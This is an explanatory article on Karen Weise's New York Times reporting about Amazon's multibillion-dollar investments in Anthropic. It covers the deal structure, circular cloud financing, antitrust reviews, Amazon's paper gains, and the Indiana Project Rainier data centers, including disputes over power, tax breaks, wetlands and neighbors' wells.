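# Karen Weise's reporting on Amazon's investments in Anthropic

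## The reporter, the 2023 deal and who wrote which story

Karen Weise is a technology correspondent for The New York Times who covers Amazon and Microsoft from Seattle. Between September 2023 and November 2024, Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude. Weise covered the investment mainly in two articles. In March 2024, she reported that Amazon had finished investing its first $4 billion. In June 2025, she and Cade Metz, a Times colleague in San Francisco, described the data centers Amazon was building for Anthropic on former farmland in Indiana.

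Weise came to the Times from Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Businessweek. She had written about policy, consumer finance and housing for the magazine in New York, then moved to the Pacific Northwest in 2014 and reported on technology from Seattle. Pui-Wing Tam, the Times's technology editor, announced her hiring in a staff note published by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. Tam singled out Weise's 2015 article about Dan Price, the head of a Seattle payments company who had won admiring coverage for promising every employee at least $70,000 a year. Weise found that much of the story around Price was illusory, and the article won her an award from SABEW, an association of business journalists. She therefore had some experience checking a company's reputation against its record, though the praise in the note comes from her new employer.

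Tam's note doesn't give a year, but 2018 is the most likely year. Nick Wingfield had covered Amazon and Microsoft for the Times from Seattle for seven years, and he has worked at The Information since 2018, according to its staff page *Nick Wingfield*. His departure from the Times would have left open the job that Weise took.

### The September 2023 deal

Amazon, best known as an online retailer, also rents computing power and software to other organizations through Amazon Web Services (AWS). In 2023, AWS was the world's largest seller of on-demand computing and data storage. But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* that many people in the industry thought AWS had fallen behind in generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. AWS had no hit product in the field and no well-known exclusive partner. Its cloud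 rival Microsoft had put $13 billion into a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and OpenAI ran its software in Microsoft's data centers.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, promising a safer and more ethically rigorous product than OpenAI's. Anthropic calls itself a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. By September 2023 it had raised more than $1 billion. Axios's *Amazon makes billion-dollar AI move with Anthropic* (2023) described Claude as well reviewed but still a small player in its market. Training and running large models takes enormous computing power, which Anthropic had to buy from other companies.

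Amazon and Anthropic announced their deal on Monday, September 25, 2023. Amazon would invest $1.25 billion in cash immediately and could invest another $2.75 billion later, for a total of up to $4 billion.

Accounts differ on who could trigger the second payment. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in a joint interview that either company could, according to the Taipei Times. The New York Times's March 2024 article, which survives in WRAL TechWire's reprint, *Amazon Adds $2.75 Billion to Its Stake in the AI Startup Anthropic*, gives only Amazon's side. Amazon had said that it held an option, and its financial filings gave it until the end of March 2024 to use it. Both accounts can be true, but they suggest different reasons for the payment. If only Amazon could trigger it, Amazon paid because it wanted more of the partnership after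 six months. If Anthropic could also trigger it, the payment might have come whatever Amazon thought by then. The executives' version is more specific and came from both sides of the deal, so it probably deserves more weight.

In return, Amazon got a minority stake, which is less than half of the company and does not by itself give control. Amazon said it would not take a seat on Anthropic's board. Selipsky and Amodei declined to disclose the size of the stake or Anthropic's valuation in the deal. The last estimate of Anthropic's value was a little over $4 billion. If Amazon had bought $4 billion of new shares at that valuation, it would have owned nearly half of Anthropic, so the word "minority" alone left a very wide range of possible sizes for the stake.

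Anthropic agreed to rely primarily on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and to move most of its software into AWS data centers. It could still use other suppliers and continued to use one.

Anthropic also agreed to build, train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, two lines of AI chips that Amazon designs. Most leading AI developers at the time depended on Nvidia chips, which were expensive and hard to get. Anthropic would buy Amazon's chips in large quantities and help develop the technology. This public commitment from a developer of leading models may have been worth as much to Amazon as the shares, because a chip that only its designer uses is hard to sell to anyone else.

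The deal also covered Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use AI models made by Amazon and other companies. Bedrock was still in early release but already offered Claude, which Amodei said accounted for much of the demand there. Both companies committed to offering future versions of Claude on Bedrock for many years, and AWS customers would get some features early, such as the ability to customize the model. Amazon's engineers, including those outside AWS, also got access to Anthropic's models.

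Under these terms, Amazon pays Anthropic for a stake, and Anthropic returns part of the money by paying Amazon for servers and chips. Axios wrote that much of the value of such deals arrives as computing time rather than dollars. The companies described this investment as cash, but a good share of it was clearly going to return to Amazon. The Times explained this return flow in its November 2024 article on Amazon's next $4 billion, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran as *Amazon invests $4 billion in Anthropic, deepening its AI ties* (2024).

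Google had invested in Anthropic earlier in 2023, before Amazon did. The Los Angeles Times put Google's investment at almost $400 million, and Axios put it at more than $300 million. Anthropic was using Google's custom chips and planned to sell its technology through Google's cloud, and Amodei said that the agreement with Google would continue. Axios cited the Wall Street Journal as observing that having both backers set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, which had tied itself to Microsoft alone. Having two rival backers presumably gave Anthropic some bargaining power with each, though Amazon's commitment was about ten times Google's.

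Amazon had often bought stakes in its partners, including cargo airlines and a maker of electric trucks, but AWS had tended to build its own products. At $4 billion, the Anthropic investment would be the largest known corporate deal directly tied to the cloud unit. Poonam Goyal, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, doubted that it would change the unit's finances in the near term and saw it as a sign that Amazon took Microsoft's apparent lead seriously.

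That reading was close to unanimous in the press. *Amazon's big bet on Anthropic looks even more important* (2023), a Fortune article by Colvin and Robison, collected the phrases that news outlets had used about AWS that autumn. The New York Times's phrase was "trying to keep pace" with Microsoft and Google. There is no basis for crediting it to Weise, even though she covers Amazon.

### Who wrote which story

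The Times's article on the September 2023 deal carries Adam Satariano's byline, and no version shared with Weise has been found. Her first confirmed article on the investment came six months later. The table lists the Times's reports on each stage of the relationship and who wrote them, where that could be established.

| Date | Subject | Byline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon's first investment, up to $4 billion | Adam Satariano |
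| March 27, 2024 | The remaining $2.75 billion of that sum | Karen Weise |
| November 22, 2024 | A further $4 billion | Unconfirmed; London dateline |
| June 24, 2025 | The Indiana data centers | Karen Weise and Cade Metz |
| April 2026 | $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more later | No Weise byline confirmed |

It is hard to tell who wrote which story partly because the Times sells its articles to other outlets, which sometimes shorten them, change their headlines or omit the author's name. WRAL TechWire's copy of the March 2024 article has a Seattle dateline and no byline, although the article appears under Weise's name elsewhere. Trusted Insight's version, *The additional investment shows the enormous resources*, gives the exact day of Amazon's announcement.

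It is harder to tell who wrote the November 2024 article. Its Hawaiian reprint also lacks a byline, but the WRAL copy shows that a reprint can omit the name of a reporter whom the Times credited. The London dateline is better evidence that Weise didn't write it, since she is based in Seattle, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from her. It is safer to attribute the article to the Times than to Weise, and not to use its wording to judge how she writes.

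Weise and Metz wrote the June 2025 story together. The San Juan Daily Star credits both in its full-text reprint, *At Amazon's biggest data center, everything is supersized for AI*. The Bangkok Post ran the story two days after the Times as *At Amazon data centre, everything is aimed at AI* (2025), with a line placing Weise in Seattle and Metz in San Francisco. A New Savanna blog post, *Amazon's new power-hogging data center in Indiana is super-mega-giant-sized* (2025), reproduces the Times's headline, both names and the date. Because they share the byline, nobody outside the paper can tell which of them wrote a given passage or did a given interview.

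Anthropic may also come up in Weise's articles on Amazon's and Microsoft's quarterly results. Prowly's *Karen Weise*, a page in a database of journalists, lists eleven of her Times articles, four of which are earnings reports. Two of those are about Amazon: "Amazon Says Operating Profits May Decline Amid Economic Uncertainty" and "Amazon Reports Strong Retail Demand, but Says Future Is Less Clear". The page gives no dates or co-authors, but the Indiana article is listed between the two, which would put one before June 2025 and one after. It is unconfirmed whether either mentions Anthropic, but it's quite possible, since Amazon's gains on its stake pass through its accounts.

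The rest of Prowly's list includes layoffs at Microsoft, a union contract for video game workers, Amazon's internet satellites, warehouse employees who lost their work permits and a river treaty with Canada. Only the Indiana article is plainly about Anthropic. Weise came to Anthropic through covering two very large companies, one of which invested in it, which partly explains why her articles start from Amazon. No separate article by her on Amazon's chips and Anthropic is confirmed, and her only confirmed reporting on the chips is in the June 2025 story.

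In April 2026 Amazon announced that it was investing another $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and might add up to $20 billion later. With the earlier $8 billion, that would bring the total to as much as $33 billion, more than eight times the investment Weise had reported as complete two years before. I have not confirmed a Weise byline on the April 2026 announcement, so her known reporting on the investment stops in June 2025.

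### The Times's own interests

The Times has two stakes of its own in the AI industry. In December 2023 it sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to build chatbots that now compete with it as a source of information. Both companies deny the claims. TheWrap, in *New York Times Adds 230,000 Digital Subscribers in 2nd Quarter* (2025), reported $3.5 million in litigation costs from the suit for the second quarter of 2025, up from $2 million a year earlier.

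The other interest is a deal, in effect since the end of May 2025, under which Amazon pays to license Times content for AI. Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times's chief executive, called it a "fair value exchange" that gave the paper control over how Amazon uses its work, and said she was open to more such deals. William Bardeen, the chief financial officer, would not say how much it brings in, but said it was helping a revenue line called "affiliate, licensing and other" grow faster. That line came to $70.5 million in the quarter, about a tenth of the company's revenue, and Amazon's payments are only part of it.

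The Times was suing Anthropic's best-known competitor and Amazon's main rival in the cloud, and from mid-2025 it was also taking Amazon's money. Both could lead a suspicious reader to expect gentle treatment of Amazon and Anthropic. There is no sign that the business side influenced Weise's articles, and the June 2025 one includes plenty that Amazon would not have liked, such as neighbors' complaints about dry wells. Newspapers print disclosures so that readers can judge this for themselves.

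The March 2024 article discloses, in a sentence in parentheses, that the Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The disclosure comes just after a passage on Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and the government's inquiry into such deals. The November 2024 article has a longer version that includes the companies' denial. Neither article could have mentioned the Times's license with Amazon, which did not yet exist.

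The June 2025 article came out less than a month after the license took effect. It was about Amazon and discussed OpenAI and Microsoft as builders of competing data centers, so there was reason to disclose both the license and the lawsuit. The San Juan reprint contains neither disclosure. The reprint may have cut them, and whether the Times original carried a disclosure is unconfirmed. There is a modest reason to suspect that it did not. The reprints of the two 2024 articles kept their disclosures even though they lost their bylines, while the San Juan reprint kept its byline and has no disclosure.

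## The March 2024 report on the money, and what later accounts add

On March 27, 2024, Weise reported that Amazon had paid Anthropic the remaining $2.75 billion of the investment it had announced six months earlier. The payment came days before the deadline at the end of March. Weise took it as a sign of how much money tech companies were investing in AI and how much Anthropic needed to keep pace with its rivals. According to NBC News' *Amazon spends $2.75 billion on AI startup Anthropic*, the payment completed Amazon's largest outside investment in three decades.

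Weise worked mostly from documents: Amazon's announcement, a blog post by the Amazon executive Swami Sivasubramanian, financial filings and an earlier Times report on Anthropic's value. The one interview was with Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, which was buying Anthropic shares. She quoted nobody from Anthropic and no independent analyst in the copy that WRAL TechWire ran. This sourcing is normal for a same-day business story and good enough for the amounts and dates, but it is weaker support for any claim about why Amazon invested.

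Walker's foundation was buying from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 for a stake of about 8%. A federal judge had approved the sale of FTX's stake the week before. FTX's estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its shares for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, which has ties to an Emirati sovereign wealth fund, and the trading firm Jane Street also bought some.

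Weise reported that Anthropic was valued at $15 billion, triple the figure of a year before, while other outlets reported $18.4 billion. The FTX sale allows a rough check. At the sale price, FTX's whole holding was worth about $1.33 billion. If that was still 8% of Anthropic, the company was worth about $16.6 billion. But FTX's percentage had probably shrunk as Anthropic issued new shares, and a holding of 7.2% would match the higher valuation. The two published figures may not conflict, since investors quote valuations both before and after adding the new investment.

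### Money out, cloud revenue back

Weise's main point was that the deal was "not just a simple equity stake." She described how, in September 2023, Amazon agreed to provide money and computing power, while Anthropic committed to using Amazon's chips and giving AWS customers early access to its models. In March 2024, Amazon had announced that it would offer the most powerful of those models, known as Claude 3. Weise compared the arrangement to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. She did not say explicitly that Anthropic pays for the computing power, so a reader could easily think Amazon was providing it free in addition to the cash.

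When Weise wrote in March 2024, Amazon was probably a lender with a claim on future shares rather than a shareholder. Day and Metz (2024), in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, reported that Amazon had the right to put in the money as a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares, usually at a later funding round. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) disclosed that its first $8 billion all took this form. The earliest conversion it listed was in the first quarter of 2025.

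The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. At that price, each dollar lent at the $2.09 conversion price could convert into almost $40 of stock.

Money invested in a startup can return as cloud revenue. Suppose a cloud company puts $100 million into an AI startup, and the startup spends $60 million of it renting the cloud company's servers, which cost $40 million to run. The cloud company can report $60 million in sales and $20 million in profit, and it still has its $100 million investment. Its net outlay is $80 million, because the $20 million profit came out of its own money. Anyone looking only at the cloud business would see $60 million of new sales and might mistake it for outside demand. But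 if the startup pays its next bill from sales to its own customers, that revenue does come from outside.

### Whether Amazon was catching up

Some of Weise's evidence suggests that Amazon was behind in AI, though she never wrote so outright. Amazon's most important AI partner was a startup it had first backed only six months earlier, and Amazon hoped the startup would help it meet the most advanced demands of AI. The arrangement also resembled the one Microsoft already had with OpenAI.

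A day later in Fortune, Goldman (2024) made the case directly in *Why Amazon’s multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn’t the game-changer*, and gave the main counterargument. AWS was still the largest cloud provider, with 31% of the world market in the last quarter of 2023, compared with 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google. A company with that large a share can release a product late and still have most of the customers it needs.

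Goldman nonetheless thought the deal showed weakness. Amazon needed Anthropic's models, but they wouldn't set Amazon apart, because Google was also an Anthropic partner. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called Amazon's first generative AI announcements "really lackluster" and saw the investment as a bit of a "desperation call" to satisfy shareholders. She also doubted that developers would rebuild their software for Amazon's chips when nearly everyone used Nvidia's tools. Anthropic had more or less agreed to do that rebuilding, which helps explain why Weise called the chip commitment a key part of the partnership.

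The worry about sales now looks dated. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue grew 39% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon projected growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Those figures don't show whether AWS has gained market share, since its rivals may have grown faster.

Amazon still depends heavily on other companies for leading models. It has its own line, Nova, but the additions to Bedrock that it promoted in the same results came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others. So Amazon seems to have caught up in renting out computing power and reselling other companies' models, but much less clearly in making its own. Weise's article fits that outcome fairly well, because she described a company buying access to AI that it hadn't built.

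### Antitrust reviews

Weise wrote that the deal stopped short of the kind of expensive acquisition that could trigger an antitrust review. Amazon had not bought Anthropic and had no board seat, and its later shares carried no votes. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) describes such stock as the usual structure for these deals. This structure lets the investor share in the gains without control and has generally kept the deals out of formal merger review.

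Weise mentioned that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had begun an inquiry into large AI deals. FTC staff published the resulting study in January 2025, warning that such partnerships could limit rivals' access to computing power, make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

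Britain's Competition and Markets Authority considered whether the partnership counted as a merger. In September 2024 it decided that it had no power to investigate further, because Anthropic's British sales and the two companies' combined market share were below the legal thresholds. That decision doesn't show that the deal was harmless. Anthropic is far larger now, so the regulator might decide differently about a new investment.

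The concern remained after both reviews ended. In November 2026, Lina Khan, who opened the FTC inquiry as the agency's chair, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Anthropic conceded part of the point in its prospectus, warning investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it while also being its backers, customers and distributors, and that the resulting conflicts are hard to predict or reduce.

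### The payments since 2024

Amazon also used convertible notes for its next $4 billion investment, in November 2024. When Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion more and up to $20 billion later, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) put Anthropic's April valuation at $350 billion before the new money. It compared this with $380 billion in a February funding round and inferred that Amazon had negotiated better terms. But the February round raised $30 billion, exactly the difference between the two figures, so it's probable that the $380 billion includes that money and that the valuation before new investment was the same in both deals. Amazon's advantage was getting the February price in April, after other investors had offered to buy in at more than $800 billion.

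Amazon disclosed that none of the additional $20 billion was available at first. Portions become available as Amazon delivers computing capacity under the cloud contract, and Anthropic can then choose to draw the money in exchange for notes or shares. Each delivery therefore increases both Anthropic's computing bill and the Amazon money available to pay it, which is an unusually direct link between an investment and the investor's own sales.

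Amazon also had an option to invest up to $5 billion in a later Anthropic funding round, with the amount deducted from the $20 billion. It invested $5 billion in the next round, leaving $15 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) put Amazon's total investment at $18 billion by the end of June 2026. In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, even if it uses less computing power than planned.

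In February 2026, Amazon made another big AI investment, agreeing to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI. Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter and must pay the other $35 billion if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares, subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with AWS. Weise described the same kind of exchange between Amazon and Anthropic in 2024, when she presented OpenAI as Anthropic's rival and Microsoft's partner. The $50 billion is well above the $33 billion that Amazon may eventually put into Anthropic.

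### Amazon's gains on paper

Amazon has recorded large paper gains on Anthropic, meaning increases in the estimated value of its investment that bring in no cash. For the first quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion, with about $12.3 billion from raising the recorded value of its shares after a change in Anthropic's price and about $4.5 billion from converting notes into shares. The gain made up more than half of Amazon's pre-tax profit for the quarter (Fortune, 2026).

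Amazon reports these gains unevenly because it leaves increases in a note's value out of profit while it holds the note, then adds some of the accumulated gain all at once when it converts the note. At the end of March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at about $74 billion, compared with the $8 billion it had invested by then.

The jump was much bigger in the second quarter, when Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion in other income, primarily from Anthropic. That was almost twice what Amazon earned from running its businesses.

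| Quarter | Pre-tax gain | Operating income | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $9.5 billion from Anthropic | $17.4 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $16.8 billion from Anthropic | $23.9 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $53.4 billion, primarily from Anthropic | $27.5 billion | $62.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | No new Anthropic gain highlighted | $28.1 billion | $20.7 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operating income was more than $10 billion higher than a year earlier, but its net income fell. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic it had recorded in the year-earlier quarter. Such gains have made net income a poor guide to how Amazon's own businesses are doing.

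Lichtenberg reported $62.9 billion in gains on private investments for the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic. That is less than the sum of the first two quarters in the table, probably in part because the second-quarter figure covers all of Amazon's other income.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a hundred times the $15 billion in Weise's article. Amazon held 14.6% of the company in nonvoting shares, worth about $161 billion at the offer price. Converting its remaining notes would add roughly $128 billion of stock and raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes can convert only while Amazon owns no more than 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing. It was already above the cap, possibly because of the shares it bought outright in 2026.

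### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call this kind of financing circular because a cloud company funds its own customer and then reports the customer's payments as revenue. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) makes this criticism of Anthropic and its backers. It adds that an AI downturn would hurt even people who own no AI stocks.

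Amazon responds that customers want more computing power than it can install. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that Amazon was adding an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up," according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Amazon also reported that large American companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. Jassy has an interest in saying this, but spending by established companies is better evidence of outside demand than spending by startups that Amazon funds.

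The circular part also appears limited. Amazon's $18 billion would cover only about a sixth of what Anthropic has promised AWS, and even $33 billion would cover less than a third. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, but it lost about $8.3 billion, even excluding the accounting effect of changes in the value of its notes and similar instruments. It still relied on investors for part of its spending.

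Amazon's backlog of signed business gives the critics a stronger argument. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the October earnings call, put AWS's backlog at $578 billion. The Anthropic and OpenAI contracts total about $248 billion, so they could make up as much as 43% of it, less whatever Amazon has already delivered. Amazon is also spending heavily to build the capacity, and over the 12 months to September 2026 its spending on property and equipment exceeded the cash from its operations by $42.4 billion.

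The larger danger is probably that Anthropic's sales could fall short. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's computing bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion through July 2033, on top of the $110 billion for Amazon. Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $27 billion a year, more than four-fifths of Anthropic's annual revenue at its early-2026 pace. Fast growth would make that manageable, but if growth stalled, Amazon could lose cloud revenue while its stake fell in value. Pressing Anthropic to pay in full would then hurt a company Amazon partly owns.

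## The June 2025 report from Amazon's data centers in Indiana

By June 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Weise and Metz reported on what Anthropic was getting besides the cash. Amazon had built seven data centers, each larger than a football stadium, on 1,200 acres of former farmland outside New Carlisle, Indiana, and it planned about 30. The finished campus would use 2.2 gigawatts of electricity. Amazon was building it all for Anthropic, which would rent the computing power. Weise had left that point unclear in March 2024.

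The campus is the first part of Project Rainier, which Amazon named after the mountain near Seattle. Amazon also planned Rainier data centers in Mississippi, and possibly in North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Meta was building a similarly sized 2-gigawatt site in Louisiana, and OpenAI was building a 1.2-gigawatt one in Texas.

The reporting was much broader than in March 2024. At least one of the two reporters evidently went to the site, because Prasad Kalyanaraman, an Amazon vice president, spoke to the Times in a construction trailer there. The reporters also interviewed Gadi Hutt, who works on Amazon's chips, and Tom Brown, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its work with Amazon. They used a permit application, the tax agreements and the local utility's forecasts, and they quoted a retired mail carrier and a consumer advocate who were unhappy with the project. But the San Juan Daily Star's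 reprint quotes no outside chip engineer, so the claims about how well the chips and cooling work come only from Amazon. The plan for 30 buildings also came only from Amazon, although permits and satellite images have since supported it.

Amazon began looking for a site before it invested in Anthropic. It was talking to electric utilities within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and more than a dozen employees had visited the Indiana farmland by the end of May 2023, four months before the Anthropic deal. So Amazon wanted a large AI campus with or without Anthropic, and could presumably rent it to another customer willing to use Amazon's chips if Anthropic left.

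### More chips, but simpler ones

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015. A year later, Annapurna's engineers in Austin, Texas, began designing Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, which never found wide use. They later developed Trainium 2 with engineers from Anthropic and tailored it to very large complexes like New Carlisle. Anthropic would rent the chips it helped design, so Amazon knew a big customer's needs in advance, which it had not with Inferentia.

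Trainium 2 is simpler and less powerful than Nvidia's best chips. Amazon bet that it could put twice as many Trainium 2 chips in each data center and get more computing power from the same amount of electricity. Hutt asked why Amazon should make "exotic engineering choices" that would only slow it down.

The smaller chips also allow simpler cooling. Google, Microsoft and Meta pack more powerful chips into their buildings and use more energy to cool them. At New Carlisle, Amazon blows outside air in through units the size of cargo containers, and in hot months it cools that air with municipal water. Kalyanaraman said this leaves more electricity for the chips.

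*Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI of what the site contains, allows a rough check of the bet on simpler chips. It equates the roughly 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in the first seven buildings with 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which makes each Trainium 2 worth about 0.6 of an H100. Two Trainium 2s, worth about 1.2 H100s, would therefore probably beat one H100 on raw speed. But the H100 dates from 2022, and two Trainium 2s probably wouldn't beat one of the much faster chips Nvidia was selling by June 2025. Amazon could still come out ahead on cost, since it doesn't have to pay Nvidia's prices.

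Brown wanted this much computing power in one place because Anthropic could use it to train a single AI system. During training, many thousands of chips each do part of a calculation, then exchange results before starting the next step. If the connections between them are slow, the chips sit idle. Putting the chips on one campus, connected by hundreds of thousands of miles of fiber, shortens the wait.

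Weise and Metz wrote that the entire complex would form one giant machine. Brown was a little more careful, saying, "If you want to do one big run, you can do it." Amazon opened the campus that October for inference as well as training, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025). Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, doesn't need the whole campus to work as one machine.

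### Electricity

The local utility, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), told regulators that large new data centers would raise the peak power it must supply in Indiana from about 2.8 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 7 gigawatts by about 2030. Weise and Metz wrote that Amazon's campus accounted for about half of the increase, which is correct, since the campus's 2.2 gigawatts is 52% of a 4.2-gigawatt rise.

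AEP expected natural gas plants to provide about three-quarters of the added power, according to a sentence New Savanna quoted from the Times article. The San Juan reprint stops just before that sentence, so it lacks at least some of the original's ending. The reprint may also have left out a disclosure of the Times's own interests, which weakens the case that the Times ran the article without one.

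Amazon Web Services' *AWS Fact Sheet Indiana* (2026) notes that BloombergNEF ranks Amazon among the world's leading corporate buyers of carbon-free energy. This is consistent with AEP's forecast, because a company can pay for solar power in one place while a utility burns gas to serve the company's data centers in another.

Weise and Metz wrote that 2.2 gigawatts could power one million homes, while Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* put it at more than 1.5 million. These figures imply 2.2 kilowatts per home for the Times and about 1.5 for Converge Digest. An average American home uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts, so 2.2 gigawatts would supply about 1.8 million homes. But homes draw far more than their average on hot afternoons, and utilities have to build for that demand. One million homes is a reasonable estimate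 for peak demand, though it is cautious for total consumption.

Amazon has since announced $15 billion of data centers in northern Indiana, with 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, in addition to the New Carlisle campus. According to The Indiana Citizen, Governor Mike Braun said in January 2026 that Amazon would "pay for every cent of their new power." He was talking about the $15 billion project, so it's unclear from his promise what will happen to the electricity bills of New Carlisle's neighbors.

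### Tax breaks

Indiana's legislature gave Amazon a 50-year break from sales tax. The Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental group that has criticized the project, estimated that the break could be worth around $4 billion. County breaks on property and technology taxes could save Amazon another $4 billion over 35 years. In return, Amazon promised to spend $11 billion on 16 buildings.

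Both sides of that exchange have probably grown. Amazon now plans almost twice as many buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the first seven alone cost $15.1 billion. That estimate includes all capital costs, so the $11 billion figure most likely leaves out many of the chips. News outlets were still calling New Carlisle an $11 billion campus in October 2025.

The estimate for the sales tax break could also be too low. Indiana's sales tax is 7%, so Amazon would save $4 billion on about $57 billion of purchases. If the break covers chips and servers, which wear out or become obsolete within several years, Amazon could spend more than that long before the 50 years end.

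### The wetland

Amazon wanted to build on a 10-acre wetland in the middle of the site, and Weise and Metz reported that the final number of buildings would depend partly on whether it got permission. Amazon described the wetland as small and shallow, and not a major nature preserve. Dan Caruso, the retired mail carrier, pointed to "the mountain of dirt they are ready to shove on those wetlands" and said wildlife depended on them.

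Two months later, the state's environmental agency ordered Amazon and its contractor to stop part of the work. Raffetto (2025) reported in *IDEM Halts Amazon Data Center Work Over Wetlands Violation* that the companies had damaged just under an acre of wetland without authorization. The damage occurred in the summer of 2024, before the Times visited.

Amazon withdrew its first permit application and filed a smaller one. According to the Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Public Notice* (2026), Amazon now proposes to fill about 4.9 acres, nearly all of them in the main wetland, the one Caruso was worried about. It would preserve 4.8 acres of that wetland, or roughly half. It would create about 10 acres of new wetland on the site and affect nearly 4,000 feet of streams, mostly ditches.

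Opponents don't accept the trade. At a public hearing in July 2026, the head of a local environmental group said the state should not reward Amazon's earlier unauthorized damage with a permit, according to ABC57's *Public voices concerns as Amazon seeks permit to impact wetlands*. The Hoosier Environmental Council's *Amazon's Data Center on Grand Kankakee Marsh* (2026) objects more broadly that the land is part of the old floodplain of a marsh that once covered more than 500,000 acres, and that nearly a third of this part of the site is still officially mapped as a flood zone. The council also doubts that Indiana's programs for replacing wetlands work.

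Amazon is right that this wetland is small, but the council's point about flooding applies to the whole site, and Amazon's description of the wetland doesn't address that point. The state had not decided on the permit by early August 2026.

### The dry wells

To lay cables and other underground infrastructure, Amazon first had to pump water out of the wet ground, a process called dewatering. In one permit application, it asked to pump 2.2 million gallons an hour for 730 days, which would total about 38.5 billion gallons if the pumps never stopped. That is the maximum Amazon requested, and it may have pumped far less. In ABC57's *The Silicon Prairie*, Matt Meersman, who directs the St. Joseph River Basin Commission, spoke of "a lot of concern" about how new development's water use would affect groundwater levels.

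Some neighbors said their wells were running dry. WVPE's *State investigates nearby well failures as Amazon, GM build* (2025) reported in May that one woman was selling her home of 20 years because she couldn't afford to drill a new well. Amazon had not yet started drawing cooling water, so if it was responsible, the more likely cause was pumping during construction. Residents also suspected a battery plant that General Motors and Samsung were building nearby. The state was examining three wells east of New Carlisle, according to InkFreeNews' *Amazon, GM Projects In St. Joseph Raise Groundwater Concerns* (2025).

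Weise and Metz's article appeared during that investigation. The state later put much of the blame on drought, but it hasn't made a convincing case in public. Its Department of Natural Resources told ABC57 for *Silicon Prairie* (2025) that groundwater was at historically normal levels, that summer drought was "certainly a factor" and that the failed wells were a shallow type more likely to fail. A spokeswoman said studies had found that the large withdrawals were not the cause, but ABC57 asked for the studies repeatedly and didn't get them.

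ABC57 noticed that the first two parts of that explanation seem to conflict, since it's hard to see how drought dried up the wells if groundwater was at normal levels. One couple's well trouble began in December 2024, before the summer drought of 2025, and they said their well had kept working through the worse droughts of 1988 and 2012. Alan Hamlet, a hydrologist at the University of Notre Dame, blamed both the drought and the data centers' pumping. The Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group, also thought pumping was the likely cause, according to 95.3 MNC's *Alliance for Great Lakes says agriculture, mining, data centers are putting strain* (2025).

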